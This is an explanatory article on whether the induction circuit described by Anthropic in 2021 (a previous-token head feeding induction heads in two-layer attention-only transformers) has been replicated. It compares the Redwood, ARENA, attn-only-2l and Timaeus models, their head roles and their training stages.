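# Replications of the induction circuit in two-layer attention-only transformers

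## What is the induction circuit, and what did the original study claim?

An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. Together they let the model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If token B came right after token A earlier, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. This works for any A and B, including pairs that were never adjacent in the training data.

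In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the induction circuit in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wanted to reverse-engineer the algorithms of small transformers from their weights. They studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers, which lack the MLP blocks, the feed-forward layers that hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They left these out partly because they had made little progress in understanding them. The induction circuit was their main finding in the two-layer version. But their detailed analysis covers one trained model, which leaves open how much of the description would hold with a second training run, someone else's code or a different way of encoding position.

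### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The 2021 models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At every position, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for being the next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

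The model carries one vector per position, called the residual stream, from input to output. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and the model learns one embedding for each vocabulary entry. Every attention head reads the vector through a linear projection and adds its output to it, so heads in later layers receive the token's embedding plus the output of earlier heads. A typical layer in the 2021 models has twelve parallel heads of 64 dimensions each, while the residual stream has 768 dimensions. Heads can therefore write to separate subspaces and never interact.

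Two separate products of weight matrices control how a head moves information from one position to another. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head attends. At the current position i, the head computes a query, W_Q x_i, from the residual stream vector x_i. At every position j up to and including i, it computes a key, W_K x_j. The attention score is the dot product of the query and the key, which Elhage and colleagues write as x_i^T W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. A softmax over these positions turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

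The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Its matrix is W_OV = W_O W_V, and the head adds W_OV x_j to the current position for every j, in proportion to the attention on j. With the attention weights fixed, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the tokens, apart from layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the study mostly ignores. This linearity justifies studying the two circuits separately.

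In a two-layer model, a head in layer 1 (the second layer, since counting starts at 0) can read what a layer 0 head wrote. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call this composition, and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) restates their three kinds according to which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier head's output: the query matrix in Q-composition, the key matrix in K-composition, and the value matrix in V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it carries. Through V-composition, two heads that each attend one position back can together bring information from two positions back. Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head.

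The study also measured how strongly two heads compose. For K-composition, the researchers multiplied the later head's W_QK by the earlier head's W_OV, then divided the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the product of the two matrices' norms. Random matrices also score above zero, so the researchers subtracted the score expected from random matrices of the same shape.

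### The algorithm on five tokens

In the input START A B C A, START is a special token at the beginning of the text. Based on the pattern alone, the next token should be B.

In layer 0, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token into the current position. When token B follows token A, the position of B then holds B's own embedding and, in another subspace, a record that A came just before it.

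In layer 1 the induction head works at the last position. It builds its query from the current token, A. It builds its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so it compares A with the predecessor of each token, and only the position of B has A as its predecessor. Suppose a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0:

| Position | Token | Predecessor on record | Score | Attention from the last A |
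|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | START | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 1 | A | START | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.932 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

The share of attention on B is e^4/(e^4+4), or 54.6 divided by 58.6, about 0.93. The OV circuit then copies the attended tokens by raising their logits. If a token with full attention would gain c, B gains 0.93c, A gains 0.034c (it occupies two positions), and START and C gain 0.017c each.

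A score of 4 is enough here only because the sequence is so short. The 2021 models have a context of 2,048 tokens, and over that length a single match at 4 against 2,047 zeros would receive less than 3 per cent of the attention. A weight of 0.93 would require a score a little above 10. When nothing matches, the toy calculation spreads attention evenly over all positions, whereas Elhage and colleagues report that their trained induction heads attend to the START token and do nothing.

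This works because the keys are shifted. The useful position holds B, which does not itself resemble the query. The position is relevant because of the token before B, so an earlier head has to copy information about that token into B's position. The query needs no such step, because the current token is already available at the position making the prediction. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) provides a check on this reasoning in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of predicting from left to right. In these models, the position that makes the prediction contains only a mask, so the query also has to come from a neighbouring token. In the six models studied, the layer 0 head contributes to both the query and the key. The term in which it supplies both together adds 2.7 to 8.3 to the attention score, and every other term stays below 2.4.

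Q-composition can also produce the behaviour in place of K-composition, even in a left-to-right model. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a circuit that does this. On the same five tokens, a layer 0 head at the last A would attend to the earlier A and copy its position, 1, instead of its token. The layer 1 head would add one to that position and attend to position 2, where B is. In a set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website that hosts the 2021 study, readers write out weights for both versions by hand.

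Anthropic's small models could not have learned the position-copying version. They add position information only when computing queries and keys, never to the residual stream, so no head has a position to copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's follow-up to the 2021 study, reports evidence of the position-copying version in GPT-2, an OpenAI model that does add positions to the residual stream.

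### Why one layer is not enough

Swapping B and C in the example turns START A B C A into START A C B A and changes the right prediction from B to C. In a one-layer model, the attention score between the last A and any earlier token depends only on those two tokens and their positions. If position is ignored, B and C each get the same attention in both strings, so the head's output cannot change. Position helps only a little. A head that always attended two places back would get both strings right, but it would fail if the distance between the two As changed.

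One-layer models also copy from context, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were largely copying heads, which attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise their probability. Sometimes the result is close to induction. For example, the vocabulary may hold " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" can then attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". This depends on which tokens tended to go together in the training data, and random text doesn't follow those patterns.

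Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of the intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice has a string of k bits, Bob has an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. In the worst case, the message needs k bits. To turn this into an induction task, they write Alice's bits in a row, with a question mark before the bit Bob wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. A model that performs induction must output Bob's bit at the final question mark.

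In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a ratio of sums over the earlier positions. Alice can compute her share of the sums without knowing Bob's index, round the totals and send them to Bob, who can finish the calculation. If the model always gets the answer right, those totals must carry k bits, so the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the input length. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, with precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough, without feed-forward blocks.

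The theorem, though, is about how model size must grow with context length, and it doesn't rule out a one-layer model at the scale used in 2021. Twelve heads, 768 dimensions and an assumed 16 bits of precision multiply to about 147,000, far more than a context of 2,048 tokens. An experiment by Olsson and colleagues gives better evidence about real models. They changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at one position with the key at the position before. In their training runs, ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from a longer context. With blended keys, a one-layer model did learn to use the extra context, and two-layer models learned to do so earlier in training. This suggests fairly directly that ordinary one-layer models lack a key that reflects the preceding token.

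### What the 2021 study claimed

Elhage and colleagues started from the composition scores. Most layer 1 heads in their two-layer model barely interacted with layer 0, and they went on to examine the few that did. Their account of this one model comes down to seven claims that other people can test:

1. One layer 0 head is a previous-token head. It attends mainly to the position just before the current one, and to a lesser extent to the current position and the one two back.
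2. Some layer 1 heads are induction heads. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* they often attend to earlier copies of the token that is about to come, for instance inside names such as "Dursley" that the model sees in several pieces.
3. K-composition from that single layer 0 head is the only significant link between the layers. (The researchers later found a software bug behind this figure, and the corrected version shows some further links.)
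4. The part of each induction head's QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head has overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as a matrix that matches each token with itself should.
5. The OV circuits of the induction heads have overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues too, as copying matrices should.
6. The induction heads still work on a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times.
7. V-composition plays little part.

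An eigenvector of the OV circuit is a weighted group of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the group raises the logits of that same group, which is roughly what copying means. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives one number per matrix, which is near 1 if nearly all the eigenvalues are positive and near 0 if they cancel out. Elhage and colleagues plotted heads by this ratio for their QK and OV circuits, and every induction head scored high on both.

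The study raises the concern that its test is circular, since the researchers selected these heads for their strong K-composition and then tested the K-composition term. It answers convincingly that a composition score measures only the size of a product, and a large matrix could just as well have negative eigenvalues or an even mixture of positive and negative ones. The selection also did not favour positive OV circuits. The test could therefore have failed, although positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies.

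On ordinary prose, a head that merely attends to plausible continuations could pass for an induction head. The random-token test rules this out by sampling tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, so that only repetition makes one continuation more plausible than another. Such text is also unlike anything in training, so success on it suggests that the head follows a general rule rather than relying on memorised pairs. The evidence from this test is a diagram of attention patterns, which is visually persuasive but hard to compare across models.

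For V-composition, the study supplements the scores with an ablation, since many weak virtual heads might still matter in total. The researchers run the model once and save all its attention patterns. They run it again with those patterns frozen, saving each head's output but adding zeros to the residual stream in its place, so that only the direct path from token to prediction remains. In each further run, they insert the head outputs saved from the previous run, which allows paths through one more head. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much the longer paths contribute. Paths through two heads added little, and among single heads the layer 1 heads mattered most. Because the attention patterns stay frozen, the ablation does not test Q- or K-composition.

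### How far the claims were meant to reach

Elhage and colleagues write that small two-layer models "often (though not always)" have a simple structure in which one layer 0 head feeds some of the layer 1 heads through their keys. They describe this two-head circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head, and mention other two-layer models in which a layer 0 head attends further back, presumably so that the induction head can match on more than one preceding token. Less than three months later, Olsson and colleagues said plainly that the earlier paper had reverse engineered a single induction head, although the team had by then done the same for others.

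### The behavioural definition

The same follow-up concedes that the 2021 study had been "a bit vague" about what counts as an induction head. It had found behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had given the whole cluster one name. Olsson and colleagues wanted to look for induction heads in 34 models, some with billions of parameters and MLP blocks, where analysing the weights was much harder. So they defined the term by what a head does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head has to show two properties there:

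- Prefix matching: the head attends to earlier tokens that came right after a previous copy of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that falls on the token that induction would pick. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum of scores, with a clear subset of heads far above chance.

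This definition is easier to apply than the weight-level account, but it establishes less. A head that copies positions, as in the GPT-2 mechanism, attends to the same B as a head that relies on K-composition, so the test cannot tell them apart. High scores also reveal little about what a head does on ordinary text. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a former Redwood Research interpretability researcher, argues that random sequences remove every other useful correlation, so a head with a more complicated role may default to induction. The post cites four heads in GPT-2 that rank in the top tenth for both matching and copying. In the circuit that picks out the right name to complete a sentence, two of them move the name to the output, while the other two act earlier and influence the name-moving heads indirectly.

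The weight-level account can fail in more ways. The wrong layer 0 head might feed the circuit, the link might run through the queries, or the eigenvalues might be mixed in sign. A replication that reports only high attention scores on repeated random tokens therefore supports claims 2 and 6 but leaves the other five untested.

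## Who repeated the work, on which models, and how independent were they?

What a replication can show depends on how much of the original it keeps. Researchers can re-run an analysis on existing weights, train a model of the same design from a new random start, or train a model of a different design on different text.

### Same weights, new weights, new designs

Re-running an analysis on existing weights can catch mistakes in the analysis, such as a bug, a badly chosen test text or an overly generous reading of an attention diagram. A second implementation might have caught the faulty composition scores in the 2021 study. But re-runs can't show whether training would produce the circuit again, however many people do them, because they all examine the same trained model. The weights of Anthropic's own two-layer model do not appear to be public, so outsiders have had to work on other models.

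Re-running the test now takes very little work, largely because of TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models. Its main tutorial, *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, computes an induction score in a few lines of code. It follows each of ten sequences of 50 random tokens with a copy, then averages the attention that each head gives, from the second copy, to the token 49 places back, which is the one an induction head would attend to. The tutorial does this for GPT-2 and then, by changing the model's name, for DistilGPT-2, a version with half as many layers.

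Changing the model name is riskier with the library's own small models. According to the same tutorial, these models saw a special start token at the beginning of every training text and "will likely break" without one, yet the tutorial's induction-score code doesn't add it. Swapping in a two-layer model without changing that code therefore tests the model on input unlike its training text. The input also lacks the token that induction heads like those of Elhage and colleagues usually attend to when nothing matches.

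*induction_experiment.py*, a script on GitHub, takes its model and test sequences from the ARENA course (described below) and is meant to remove every head that induction does not need. It is supposed to track the average logit of the correct next token in the repeated half of each sequence. Instead, it averages the logit of the token already at each position over the whole sequence. The remaining heads are therefore not selected for induction.

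The seed fixes a model's random starting weights and often the order of its training text, so a circuit that appears when the same design is retrained with several seeds does not depend on one lucky start. Before training, heads in the same layer differ only by random noise, so the induction head may have a different number in each run, and a fair comparison has to match heads by what they do. Even when the matched heads agree, the agreement may come from something all the runs share, such as the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) or the way the model encodes position.

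Testing a model with a new architecture and new training text removes more of these shared causes, so a success is better evidence about small transformers in general. A failure is harder to interpret because the architecture, data and length of training may all have changed at once, and often the test has changed too.

### The models

**Redwood Research**, an AI safety organisation, studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the work, which was mainly meant to demonstrate a method called causal scrubbing. The method tests an explanation of a model by replacing the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

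The Redwood researchers identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. They then tested where the induction heads get their queries, keys and values. The simple account of the circuit recovered only 35 per cent of what the two heads contribute to the model's predictions.

Redwood's model uses layer normalisation and "shortformer" positions. *Further comments*, a set of notes on the TransformerLens library, explains the position scheme. The model learns a vector p for each position and computes queries and keys as W_Q(x + p) and W_K(x + p), where x is the residual stream vector. It computes values from x alone, so p never enters the residual stream.

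Hugging Face hosts two uploads of a Redwood two-layer model, NeelNanda's *redwood-attn-only-2l* and ArthurConmy's *redwood_attn_2l* (2023). Both are probably copies of the model in Redwood's post.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 study, wrote the TransformerLens library after leaving Anthropic and trained twelve small models to go with it. They have one to four layers, and each depth comes in an attention-only version and two versions with MLP blocks. The two-layer attention-only model, attn-only-2l, has a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens, 80 per cent from the web collection C4 and 20 per cent Python code. About 200 snapshots from training are available, so users can see how its heads form.

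All models of the same depth started from the same initial weights and saw the data in the same order. This makes it easier to see what the MLP blocks change, but the set has no second seed of attn-only-2l. The library offers five seeds of each of two Stanford replications of GPT-2, but these models are much larger and have MLP blocks. The weights of attn-only-2l appear to be in NeelNanda's *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*, a Hugging Face repository that at one point showed 1,148 downloads in a month.

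Callum McDougall created ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), an AI safety training programme whose exercises and solutions are free online. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) describes an early section in which students look for induction heads, analyse QK and OV circuits and compute composition scores. By August 2026 the course's GitHub repository had 777 forks (personal copies), so this is probably one of the most frequently re-run analyses of the circuit. These replications are less independent because students can look up the expected results.

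The model is nearly a copy of the 2021 design. The configuration in *induction_experiment.py* gives it two layers of twelve heads, 64 dimensions per head, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens, all matching Anthropic's figures. Its vocabulary of 50,278 tokens is about the same size. With these dimensions, it should have roughly 83.5 million parameters. About 77 million convert tokens into residual stream vectors and back, and fewer than 5 million belong to the attention heads. The weights are public as callummcdougall's *attn_only_2L_half*.

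Like Redwood's model, the ARENA model uses shortformer positions, but it has no layer normalisation, which affects tests on the weights. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from each residual stream vector, divides by the vector's size, and applies a learned scale and shift. *Further comments* shows that everything except the division can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division depends on the text, so in most models, unlike the ARENA model, a product of weight matrices describes an attention score only up to a factor that varies from position to position.

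Hoogland and colleagues at the research group Timaeus trained the 3-million-parameter model for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. It has two attention-only layers with eight heads each. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes its later history. The model was trained for 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, with the GPT-2 vocabulary cut from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000. The smaller vocabulary splits words into more tokens, so every repeated name becomes a repeated sequence, which probably gives induction heads more to predict.

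Wang and colleagues studied four models with the same architecture and training distribution but different starting weights and data orders. They identified the induction heads in the first model by their prefix-matching scores and tracked K-composition over training. To compare the four seeds, they used susceptibility, which roughly measures whether small changes to one head's weights that hurt the model overall also hurt its prediction of a particular token. If the changes hurt that prediction more than average, the susceptibility is negative, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the head helps predict the token. Susceptibilities distinguished the circuit's heads in all four seeds.

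**Models trained on artificial tasks.** A program generates the training sequences for these models, which are usually tiny. For example, *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution…* studies models with one or two layers, four heads and a 32-dimensional residual stream, trained on sequences of letters. They have no layer normalisation, and their position vectors are fixed sinusoids rather than learned, and are added only to the queries and keys.

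Models trained on artificial tasks take little compute to retrain many times, but the task's designer also decides how much copying improves the model's predictions. An induction circuit in one of these models shows that the architecture can learn the circuit when copying helps enough, but not whether copying helps enough in ordinary text. Some artificial tasks produce a different circuit altogether.

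The table compares the models trained on ordinary text or code with the artificial-task example. "Seeds" is the number of separately trained copies of the same two-layer design, and a dash marks a missing detail.

| Model | Size | Training data | Position encoding | Layer normalisation | Seeds | What researchers tested | Public weights and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | 2 layers, 12 heads each, width 768 | – | queries and keys only | left out of the analysis | 1 in detail | all seven claims | apparently no weights |
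| Redwood | 2 layers, 8 heads each | – (tested on OpenWebText) | shortformer | yes | 1 | head roles; sources of the induction heads' queries, keys and values | weights of a Redwood model; some code |
| attn-only-2l | 2 layers, width 512 | 22 billion tokens of web text and Python | learned vectors | – | 1 | head roles, from attention patterns | weights and analysis library |
| ARENA | 2 layers, 12 heads each, width 768 | – | shortformer | no | 1 | head roles, random-token test, composition scores, QK and OV circuits | weights, exercises and solutions |
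| Timaeus | 2 layers, 8 heads each, 3 million parameters | subset of the Pile | – | yes | 4 | head roles and K-composition; susceptibilities in all four seeds | – |
| Letter sequences | 1 or 2 layers, 4 heads each, width 32 | generated letters | fixed waves, queries and keys only | no | – | behaviour of heads on the task | – |

### How independent was the work?

Much of the replication work depends on Neel Nanda, who co-authored the 2021 study and was a core contributor to the follow-up by Olsson and colleagues. Nanda also wrote the TransformerLens library, trained attn-only-2l and uploaded a copy of a Redwood model. The ARENA exercises use TransformerLens, whose main features Nanda modelled on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool. A student who finds an induction head in attn-only-2l with the tutorial's score therefore relies on Nanda for the model, the software and the test.

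I don't think this is a reason to distrust the finding, since anyone can read the code and inspect the weights.

A mistaken convention in the library would still affect everyone who uses it. In an interview with Filan, Nanda said there was little data on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones, and named Anthropic's own follow-up paper as the main source.

Redwood is a separate organisation, but it was in contact with the original team. It reported on the circuit in an invited comment on the follow-up paper. Its researchers also described their scrubbing experiment to some of that paper's authors and asked them to guess the result. The guesses were roughly right, so the people who had proposed the simple account already expected it to leave a good deal unexplained. The contact does not seem to have softened Redwood's conclusion that the simple account is "quite incorrect"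 for these heads.

The models are also less varied than their number suggests. *Further comments* says the library includes shortformer positions mostly because they make it easier for induction heads to form. It offers a tentative explanation, that a model with positions in the residual stream has two ways to build the circuit, while a shortformer model has only one. Redwood's model and the ARENA model use shortformer positions, and Anthropic's models and the letter-sequence models also keep positions out of the residual stream. When induction heads in these models turn out to rely on K-composition, the design has already largely ruled out the main alternative, position copying.

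The Timaeus work is the most independent of the replications. It used its own model, vocabulary and seeds, and susceptibilities don't rely on attention patterns or composition scores. The researchers knew which heads they hoped to see, and they took their definitions of prefix matching and K-composition from Anthropic. But the susceptibility analysis treats every head in a layer alike, so the circuit's heads might not have stood out.

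None of these projects mainly set out to replicate the 2021 study. Redwood was demonstrating a method, ARENA teaches, Nanda's models are for other people's research, and Timaeus studies how networks develop during training. As a result, the coverage is uneven. The ARENA exercises test the widest range of the original claims, but on a single set of weights, while the four Timaeus seeds have had a narrower set of tests.

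## Do the two head roles appear every time?

Researchers have found at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head in each of the Anthropic, Redwood, ARENA and Timaeus models. The number of heads in each role varies, even between training runs that differ only in their seed. It also depends on the cutoff researchers choose, since the tests for both roles give continuous scores.

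Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting both from 0, so head 1.6 is head number 6 in the second layer.

### How to find the heads

Let A(i, j) be the share of its attention that a head at position i gives to position j. On a sequence of n tokens, at positions 0 to n − 1, the previous-token score is the head's average attention one place back:

previous-token score = (A(1, 0) + A(2, 1) + … + A(n − 1, n − 2)) / (n − 1)

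As in the TransformerLens tutorial, the induction score uses a block of T random tokens followed by a copy. The token at position i in the copy also occurs at i − T, so the token that followed it there is T − 1 places back from i. The score is the average attention at that offset:

induction score = (A(T, 1) + A(T + 1, 2) + … + A(2T − 1, T)) / T

With the block X Y Z, T is 3 and the relevant offset is 2:

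| Position | Token | Target for the previous-token score | Target for the induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | – | – |
| 1 | Y | X at position 0 | – |
| 2 | Z | Y at position 1 | – |
| 3 | X | Z at position 2 | Y at position 1 |
| 4 | Y | X at position 3 | Z at position 2 |
| 5 | Z | Y at position 4 | X at position 3 |

A head that gives the three induction targets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention has an induction score of 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions up to the current one scores about 0.21 here, which is high for a head that isn't doing induction. With a block of 50 tokens, an even spread scores about 0.014. Adding a start token at the front moves every position up by one but leaves the offset at T − 1.

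A head that always attends T − 1 places back, whatever the tokens are, would also get a high induction score. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a test that avoids this. They made 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens, each with a token A followed by B in the first half and a second A in the second half. The distance between the two As varies, so a head that attends at a fixed offset wouldn't score highly. For previous-token heads, they used another 10,000 random sequences, 16 to 64 tokens long, and measured only the attention from the last token to the one before it.

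Their appendix defines the induction score as attention from the second A to the first A, whereas an induction head should attend to the B that comes after the first A. If the researchers computed it that way, an induction head would score close to zero. This is probably a mistake in the description, because a different test on the same model picked out the same heads. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, disabled each head in turn, collected the predictions that worsened most, and checked where the head had been attending. They counted a head as an induction head only if its strongest attention fell on the earlier B.

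### Why attention scores are not enough

A head could attend to the right token but write a vector too small to change any prediction. *Interpretability* (cohlem, 2025), a set of study notes on induction circuits, therefore recommends also checking a head's direct logit attribution.

Since every head adds its output to the residual stream, the logit of a token t splits into one term for the embedding and one for each head. The term for head h is u_t · o_h, where o_h is the vector the head adds at that position and u_t is a vector the model has learned for t. (If the model has layer normalisation, researchers usually treat the division by the vector's size as a fixed number.) When X appears a second time in the example, an induction head should have a large positive term for Y.

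Probabilities don't split up in this way. As cohlem points out, adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Direct logit attribution works well for induction heads but can miss a previous-token head. A previous-token head's output matters mainly because a layer 1 head uses it, so its direct contribution to the correct token's logit may be close to zero. Ablation also captures this indirect effect, because the researcher replaces a head's output, runs the rest of the model as usual, and measures how much the loss rises.

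The replacement can be zeros, the head's average output, or its output on some other text. cohlem advises against zeros, since they can put the residual stream in a state that never occurred in training. Wang and colleagues (2024) tried all three on every head of the Timaeus model, at many points in training, and found mostly the same curves. Ablating either of the two previous-token heads hurt the model's performance more and more as the induction heads formed, as one would expect if later heads had started to depend on them.

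In the same ablations, induction head 1.7 stood out clearly from the rest of its layer, but the other induction head, 1.6, was harder to tell apart from heads with other roles. This may be because the two heads overlap, so that when one is ablated the other performs part of its function. If so, ablating them one at a time understates how much the model relies on the pair.

### The heads in the ARENA and Timaeus models

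In the ARENA model, 0.7 is the previous-token head, and 1.4 and 1.10 are the induction heads. The other 21 heads are outside the circuit. cohlem doesn't name the model in their notes, but it appears to be the same one, tested with a block of 50 random tokens shown twice after a start token. They correctly identify head 7 as the previous-token head in layer 0. They list the layer 1 induction heads as "4 and 7" in one place and as 4 and 10 a few lines later. The 7 is presumably a mix-up with the layer 0 head.

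The Timaeus model has a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its makers built it with TransformerLens and used shortformer-style positions, so it is more similar to the Redwood and ARENA models than its separate origin might suggest. In the training run they studied most closely, heads 0.1 and 0.4 are previous-token heads, and heads 1.6 and 1.7 are induction heads. Head 0.5 is a current-token head, which attends almost entirely to its own position.

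Wang and colleagues (2024) call the other eleven heads multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "neither … nor". To classify the heads, they replaced each head's output with its average and ran the model on 100,000 samples of training text. They then grouped the 1,000 predictions that worsened the most by type. For head 1.5, 98 per cent of these involved closing a bracket, a quotation mark or something similar. Head 1.0 mostly helped with numbers, prices and phrases such as "years ago".

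The label "multigram" is partly a catch-all. The researchers first set aside the previous-token and induction heads, then assigned each remaining head to the pattern that explained the largest share of its predictions, even if that share was well under half. They also checked the unexplained cases by hand for most of these heads.

Two heads with the same role can do different jobs. The predictions that depended on head 0.1 often involved proper nouns, while those that depended on head 0.4 often involved dates or runs of spaces. Of the two induction heads, 1.6 did more with punctuation and special characters, which suggested that it had specialised in code.

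The researchers had predicted this from another measurement, the local learning coefficient. It roughly estimates how much information it takes to specify weights that keep the loss low, and it can be calculated for one head at a time. The two induction heads had almost the same value on the training text, but on code from GitHub, head 1.6 had a clearly higher value than the other.

### Four training runs

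Wang and colleagues (2025) list the heads for all four seeds of the Timaeus design in an appendix. The last column gives the number of the sixteen heads not covered by the other columns.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 and 1.7 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.0 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 and 1.3 | 11 |

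All three roles appear in every run. Two runs have one previous-token head and one induction head, and the other two have two of each. The counts match in every run, but four runs are too few to show that each induction head is paired with its own previous-token head. If two of the runs had two previous-token heads, two had two induction heads, and the two counts were independent, they would still match in all four runs one time in six.

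The counts are a little uncertain. Wang and colleagues (2024), who made the original classification, count a head as a previous-token head if it "strongly and systematically" attends to the previous token, but they give no numerical cut-off. They list one previous-token head for seed 2, yet in the same appendix they refer to "one of the previous-token heads" in that run. This may just be loose wording, or seed 2 may have a second, weaker head that falls just short of their criterion.

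*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same heads. All three papers rely on one classification by overlapping teams, so their agreement doesn't count as three separate confirmations.

Baker and colleagues add a different kind of evidence. They estimated each head's susceptibility to many individual tokens in context, drawn from thirteen kinds of text. They then ran a principal component analysis on each layer separately to find the combinations of heads along which the susceptibilities vary most.

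The first component was nearly uniform, which means that on most tokens all the heads in a layer responded alike. The second component separated the previous-token and current-token heads from the multigram heads in layer 0, and the induction heads from the rest in layer 1. It also separated repeated sequences in the text from word endings.

The division matched the list of heads in all four runs. Eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, even though some splits are more probable than others. This is good evidence that the circuit's heads form a recognisable group in each run, but the grouping explains only a small part of how the heads respond to text. In seed 1, the second component accounts for 1.8 per cent of the variation in layer 0 and 0.4 per cent in layer 1, while the first accounts for more than 95 per cent in both.

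The current-token role is the only one with the same number of heads in every run, but the 2021 account of the circuit doesn't include it. Current-token heads group with the previous-token heads by susceptibility. Wang and colleagues (2024) write that they don't fully understand what the current-token head does. A head that attends only to its own position can't move information between tokens, so it can only transform what is already there, perhaps into a form that later heads can use more easily.

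The current-token head may also be less distinct than the table suggests. The same researchers grouped the heads of seed 1 by how their local learning coefficients changed over training, then applied those groups to the other seeds. The groups mostly carried over, but in seed 3 the current-token head did not separate from the other layer 0 heads.

### Which heads form first?

In seed 1, the previous-token heads came before the induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues divided the run of about 50,000 steps into five stages:

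| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | the model learns which tokens commonly follow each other |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | it learns common longer sequences and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | the previous-token scores of 0.1 and 0.4 rise |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | the induction scores of 1.6 and 1.7 rise |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | no major change identified |

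The stage boundaries mark where the local learning coefficient of the whole model levelled off, and were chosen without using the attention scores. The match between stages and heads is therefore a finding, but it is approximate. Some layer 0 heads already attended more to the previous token in LM2, and the scores of 0.1 and 0.4 kept rising through LM4. The weights of the future circuit heads also began to align with each other in LM2, before the attention patterns showed much sign of the circuit.

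This order makes sense because an induction head that matches on the preceding token has nothing to match until an earlier head has recorded that token. A previous-token head can be useful by itself, because knowing the last two tokens helps to predict common three-token sequences, so it can develop before any induction head does.

The induction heads did not appear together either. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that head 1.7 formed several thousand steps before head 1.6. They tracked how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a measure of how much it gains from longer context. They then disabled one induction head and observed when the gain from the other appeared. The timing agreed with the two heads' local learning coefficients on code. So for part of LM4, this model probably had two previous-token heads and only one working induction head.

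A head can also change its role during training. Around step 8,500, the heads that later made up the circuit were still helping to predict simple multigrams. Head 0.7 (in layer 0) later specialised in brackets, but at that point it was completing words such as "transient" and "transformation".

It is less certain that the other seeds followed the same timetable. Hoogland and colleagues report stages LM1 to LM4 in all five runs they compared, while Wang and colleagues (2024) report that some of their runs have no LM3. Both findings are about the learning coefficient of the whole model, which falls during LM3 in seed 1, and not directly about the heads. The stage boundaries depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau, which could explain the disagreement. A run without a visible LM3 may still form its previous-token heads first.

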